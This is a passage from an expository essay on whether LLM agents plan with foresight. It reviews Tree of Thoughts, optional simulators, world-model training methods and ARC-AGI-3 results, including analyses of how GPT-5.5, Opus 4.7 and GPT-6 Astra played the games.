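"Tree of Thoughts" tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player could start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. After each step, GPT-4 rated the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", partly by quickly trying a few ways to continue, and the program kept the five best options.

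GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles when it wrote out its steps in one go and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. With 100 ordinary attempts per puzzle, it solved 49%. About 60% of the ordinary attempts failed at the first step, leaving numbers that could no longer make 24. Looking ahead is most useful for avoiding this kind of early mistake.

Results on crosswords depended heavily on GPT-4's evaluations. GPT-4 sometimes judged a correct word to be impossible because the word was rare. For example, it mistook "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling. When Yao and colleagues stopped the program from dropping options that GPT-4 judged impossible, the search reached the solutions to three puzzles it had previously missed. But it got only 41.5% of words right overall, down from 60%, so dropping options did more good than harm.

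Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, class Tree of Thoughts as "internal simulation". This is reasonable if the search program counts as part of the system. The model proposes and rates the steps, but the program stores the alternatives, determines when to go back and selects which to pursue. In Blocksworld, the program also supplies the candidates and part of the evaluation. The control condition is therefore met mostly by human-written code. Han and colleagues also note that when one model both generates and checks ideas, it may fail to detect its own errors.

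*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) surveys later methods of this kind, which differ in what they evaluate. ReST-MCTS\*, for example, scores the reasoning so far, while Retro-Search continues from a step to a final answer and scores that answer. The 2023 results are mainly of historical interest, since reasoning models can now do some of this searching in their written reasoning.

### An optional simulator

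If a model predicts poorly, developers can give it an accurate simulator and let the model decide when to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models that can process images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, find their way to a target in a 3D building, move objects with a robot arm, or play Sokoban. At each turn, an agent could act or try out up to three actions in a copy of the environment. The copy followed the same rules as the real environment, so simulator errors couldn't explain poor results.

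The researchers compared agents that had no information about the simulator, agents that could choose to use it, and agents instructed to simulate before every action.

| Model | Episodes with simulation, when optional | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with forced use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
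| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

With the optional simulator, six of the nine models did worse on average. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by one and two percentage points. GPT-5 gained most on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%. Its rate in Sokoban rose from 6% to 14%, but the percentages imply only 64 levels, so it solved nine levels instead of four.

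In their summary, Qian and colleagues report that some agents simulated in fewer than 1% of cases, that agents misused the predictions in about 15%, and that performance fell by up to 5%. The first figure comes from a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator was a fallible video generator. In the agent tasks, every model simulated in at least 7% of episodes, and the largest average drop in performance was 8 percentage points, for Llama-4-Maverick.

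To find out why simulation helped or hurt, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of episodes. They checked 60 of its judgements by hand and agreed with its main explanation in 82% of them. The agents often got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without acting, and sometimes misread the simulator's output. The researchers conclude that the agents had trouble deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. In the image questions, the models mostly used the simulator to confirm one guess rather than to compare several. The researchers recommend simulating several possibilities and choosing between them.

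This diagnosis is plausible, but the study's design may exaggerate the harm. In the published procedure, each simulation uses one of the agent's 15 turns. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini averaged 13.9 simulations out of 14.7 steps per navigation task, which left it almost no turns to move. Episodes with more simulations also succeeded less often. The lost turns could explain part of this, and agents may also simulate more when a task is already going badly.

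Chance also affected the results. GPT-5 never used the simulator for the image questions, yet on one set of these questions, 6.9% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 6.5% from right to wrong when the simulator was available. Simulation can't have caused these changes, though the longer instructions might have influenced some answers. Some of the help and harm in the other comparisons was probably also variation between runs.

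Another explanation is that a capable model may not need the tool. An agent that can work out where a step on the lake will take it gains nothing by simulating the step, and doing so uses up a turn. This could explain why GPT-5 simulated less often than GPT-5-mini, but it fits the other tasks less well. GPT-5 succeeded in only 19% of the robot-arm tasks without the simulator, yet it used the simulator in only 7% of them when it was available. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest success rate of all the models and also simulated least. At least some of these agents didn't recognise when they needed help.

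### Training agents to predict

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), by researchers at Columbia, Microsoft and Dartmouth, tries to improve the agent's own predictions. The agent first acts in an environment and records what happened after each action. During training, it receives the history and an action, reasons in writing, and predicts what it will observe next. A separate model converts the predicted and actual observations into vectors, E(*ŝ*) and E(*s*), and the agent earns a reward of 1 if their meanings are close enough:

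1 − cos(E(*ŝ*), E(*s*)) < threshold

The reward is otherwise 0. An agent can earn the reward without matching the exact wording or being told whether it completed a task. The researchers used GRPO for this training, and in some runs they then added ordinary reinforcement learning for completing tasks.

They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks described in text, and with an 8-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench, in which the agent handles customer-service requests.

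| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Copying the exact next observation | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Predicting its meaning | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Completing tasks | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Copying, then completing tasks | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Predicting its meaning, then completing tasks | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Learning to predict more than doubled the agent's success rate on ALFWorld, although it had received no reward for success. This resembles latent learning in rats. When the researchers added rewards for completing tasks, earlier training in prediction raised success from 79.2% to 90.1% in ALFWorld's unfamiliar settings and from 82.1% to 86.7% in familiar ones. The gain was larger in unfamiliar settings, where one would expect a transition model to be most useful. The gains on τ²-Bench are less certain because the results varied by several points between runs.

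The experiment doesn't show that the trained agent predicts the results of its options before it acts. Practice in prediction may instead have improved its cached policy, for example by teaching it that drawers have to be open before it can take things out of them.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a more direct way to teach comparison. The agent tries alternatives to an expert's actions, and a stronger model writes an explanation of why the expert's choice led to a better result. The agent then learns from both the explanations and the expert's actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* repeated this method and found that the explanations added very little to imitation. The method scored 83.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 82.5% for imitation alone, and 45.0% on τ²-Bench, compared with 43.7%.

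Two other methods make prediction part of each decision. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), a second language model learns to predict the results of actions, and the agent sees imagined futures before it chooses. How far ahead these futures extend depends on the situation. *WMLLM* (2026) deals with problems in which the agent proposes a solution and then learns how good it is. The agent must predict the result before trying the solution, and its prediction error affects its reward. This encourages accurate predictions, but an agent that predicts accurately could still choose badly.

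Developers can also use a language model as a simulator for training other agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on more than 10 million records of agents using terminals, phones, websites and other software. The models predict what will appear on the screen after a command. The larger version scored only 58.7 out of 100 for the quality of its predictions, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3, and only 37.8 for predicting the results of web searches.

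Practising in this simulator still improved agents. In one experiment, the simulator invented worlds with their own facts, so that an agent had to search instead of answering from memory. Agents trained this way scored 50.3% on real searches, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. But practice with simulated software tools did not help when the simulator lacked enough information about the starting state. The score on one test fell from 32.4% to 31.5%, but rose to 36.1% when the simulator received detailed instructions about the environment.

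As in Dennett's flight simulator, the mistakes an agent makes while practicing do no real damage, but the agent may learn a cached policy. The Qwen team cites Richens and colleagues' theorem as a reason to build world models. It also trained agents to predict the next observation themselves, and reports that this improved results on seven benchmarks.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games in which an agent's score depends on how few actions it takes as well as on whether it succeeds. Most tests of agents score only success. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players have up to five keys and an undo command, and in some games they can click on a cell. They get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers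 and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish. Later levels usually combine rules from earlier ones. Random play should almost never succeed, except on the easy first level.

For each completed level, the basic score is

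score = (actions by a typical person / actions by the agent)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level. If it is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Agents get limited extra credit for beating the human figure, later levels count for more, and the test stops any agent that reaches five times the human figure. Only commands sent to the game count as actions, so an agent can reason or run other programs for any length of time without affecting its score.

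This makes the score relevant to Popperian foresight. An agent that learns only by trial and error has to take a bad action to find out that it is bad, and each bad action lowers its score. An agent that can predict the result can reject the action without lowering its score. It still has to take some actions to discover the rules, but it can choose ones that are likely to reveal a lot about them.

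In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. An agent that completed every level with four times as many actions as a person would have scored about 6%, so these models must have failed to complete most levels. Later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
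|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Some recent models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55%, despite scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which models work out a rule from a few finished examples. Skill at finding rules in examples is evidently not enough for games in which the player must act to produce the examples.

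### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had seen that one command turned the container and another applied the paint. It had learned the effects of single actions, which is part of a transition model, but it never combined them into a plan.

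The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong ideas. This is a risk for any system that learns about the world from text, because a superficial resemblance can bring up the wrong knowledge.

Models sometimes finished a level without an accurate world model of it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

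The two models also tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 often settled on a wrong theory and acted on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept switching to others. In a game with mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring but then considered Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In terms of the four conditions, GPT-5.5 had candidates, but its evaluation of them was not stable enough to control its actions.

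This account relies on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out things that influenced their actions. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize asked it to explain itself in a separate set-up. But the replays independently show that the models kept taking useless actions.

### What changed by GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two set-ups. In the standard one, the model decides which notes to carry from one turn to the next. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the other. The results list gives 99.95% for GPT-6, so the list's scores for the leading models probably come from set-ups that preserve more than the model's own notes.

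With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an agent that could finish the games would need to explore more than people do.

Astra's notes in the standard set-up help explain the improvement over GPT-5.5. Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. One note listed the lengths of several moving parts. Another contained the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 stand for the colours of the parts. Astra had therefore worked out a sequence of actions before taking them, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do with the container and the paint. But a note like this doesn't show whether Astra considered and rejected other plans.

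The clearest case of simulation comes from a third set-up, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. Such a system can test routes in code and avoid the ones that lead into a guard. Astra wrote both the search program and the transition model, whereas in RAP people wrote the search program and the language model supplied the predictions. Much more of the foresight therefore belongs to the model in PRO-LONG.

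### Fewer actions and foresight

The low number of actions is good evidence against simple trial and error. Astra was new to the games and had no instructions, yet it usually found a solution in fewer actions than a typical person. It must have ruled out many bad actions without trying them. It could have done so by simulating their results, but there are other ways to choose good actions.

Training on similar games might explain Astra's score. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate large numbers of puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, and learn from the solutions. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. A model with enough practice on similar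 games might recognise the type of game and apply a cached policy. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. There is no direct evidence that such training explains Astra's score.

Memory is another factor. An agent that forgets what a button does has to press it again, which uses up an action. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" when the software preserved its earlier work. In the standard set-up, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting. The difference therefore had more to do with what the model could remember than with how long it reasoned. The 96.7% score also suggests that Astra didn't need a long written simulation before each action. It may have predicted results in its hidden states or in short replies, or simply had a good sense of which action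 to take.

The software around a model can also affect its score by including strategies from people who know the games. In an early test, a set-up from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. The two main set-ups for Astra contain no advice about particular games, so such strategies can't explain its results.

Astra's lower action counts don't show that it has more foresight than people. The participants received $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer actions, so someone who could think ahead may still have pressed a few buttons to see what happened because that was quicker. The games are also entirely predictable, so an agent that has understood the rules can plan a whole level without allowing for chance.

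Researchers could test for foresight more directly by changing one entry in Astra's notes, such as the length of a moving part, and letting the model continue. In the standard set-up, the model has to rely on these notes. If it chooses actions by working out their results, it should switch to a plan that would be right for the new length, even in a position it has never seen. The change might make little difference if the model has only recognised the type of game.
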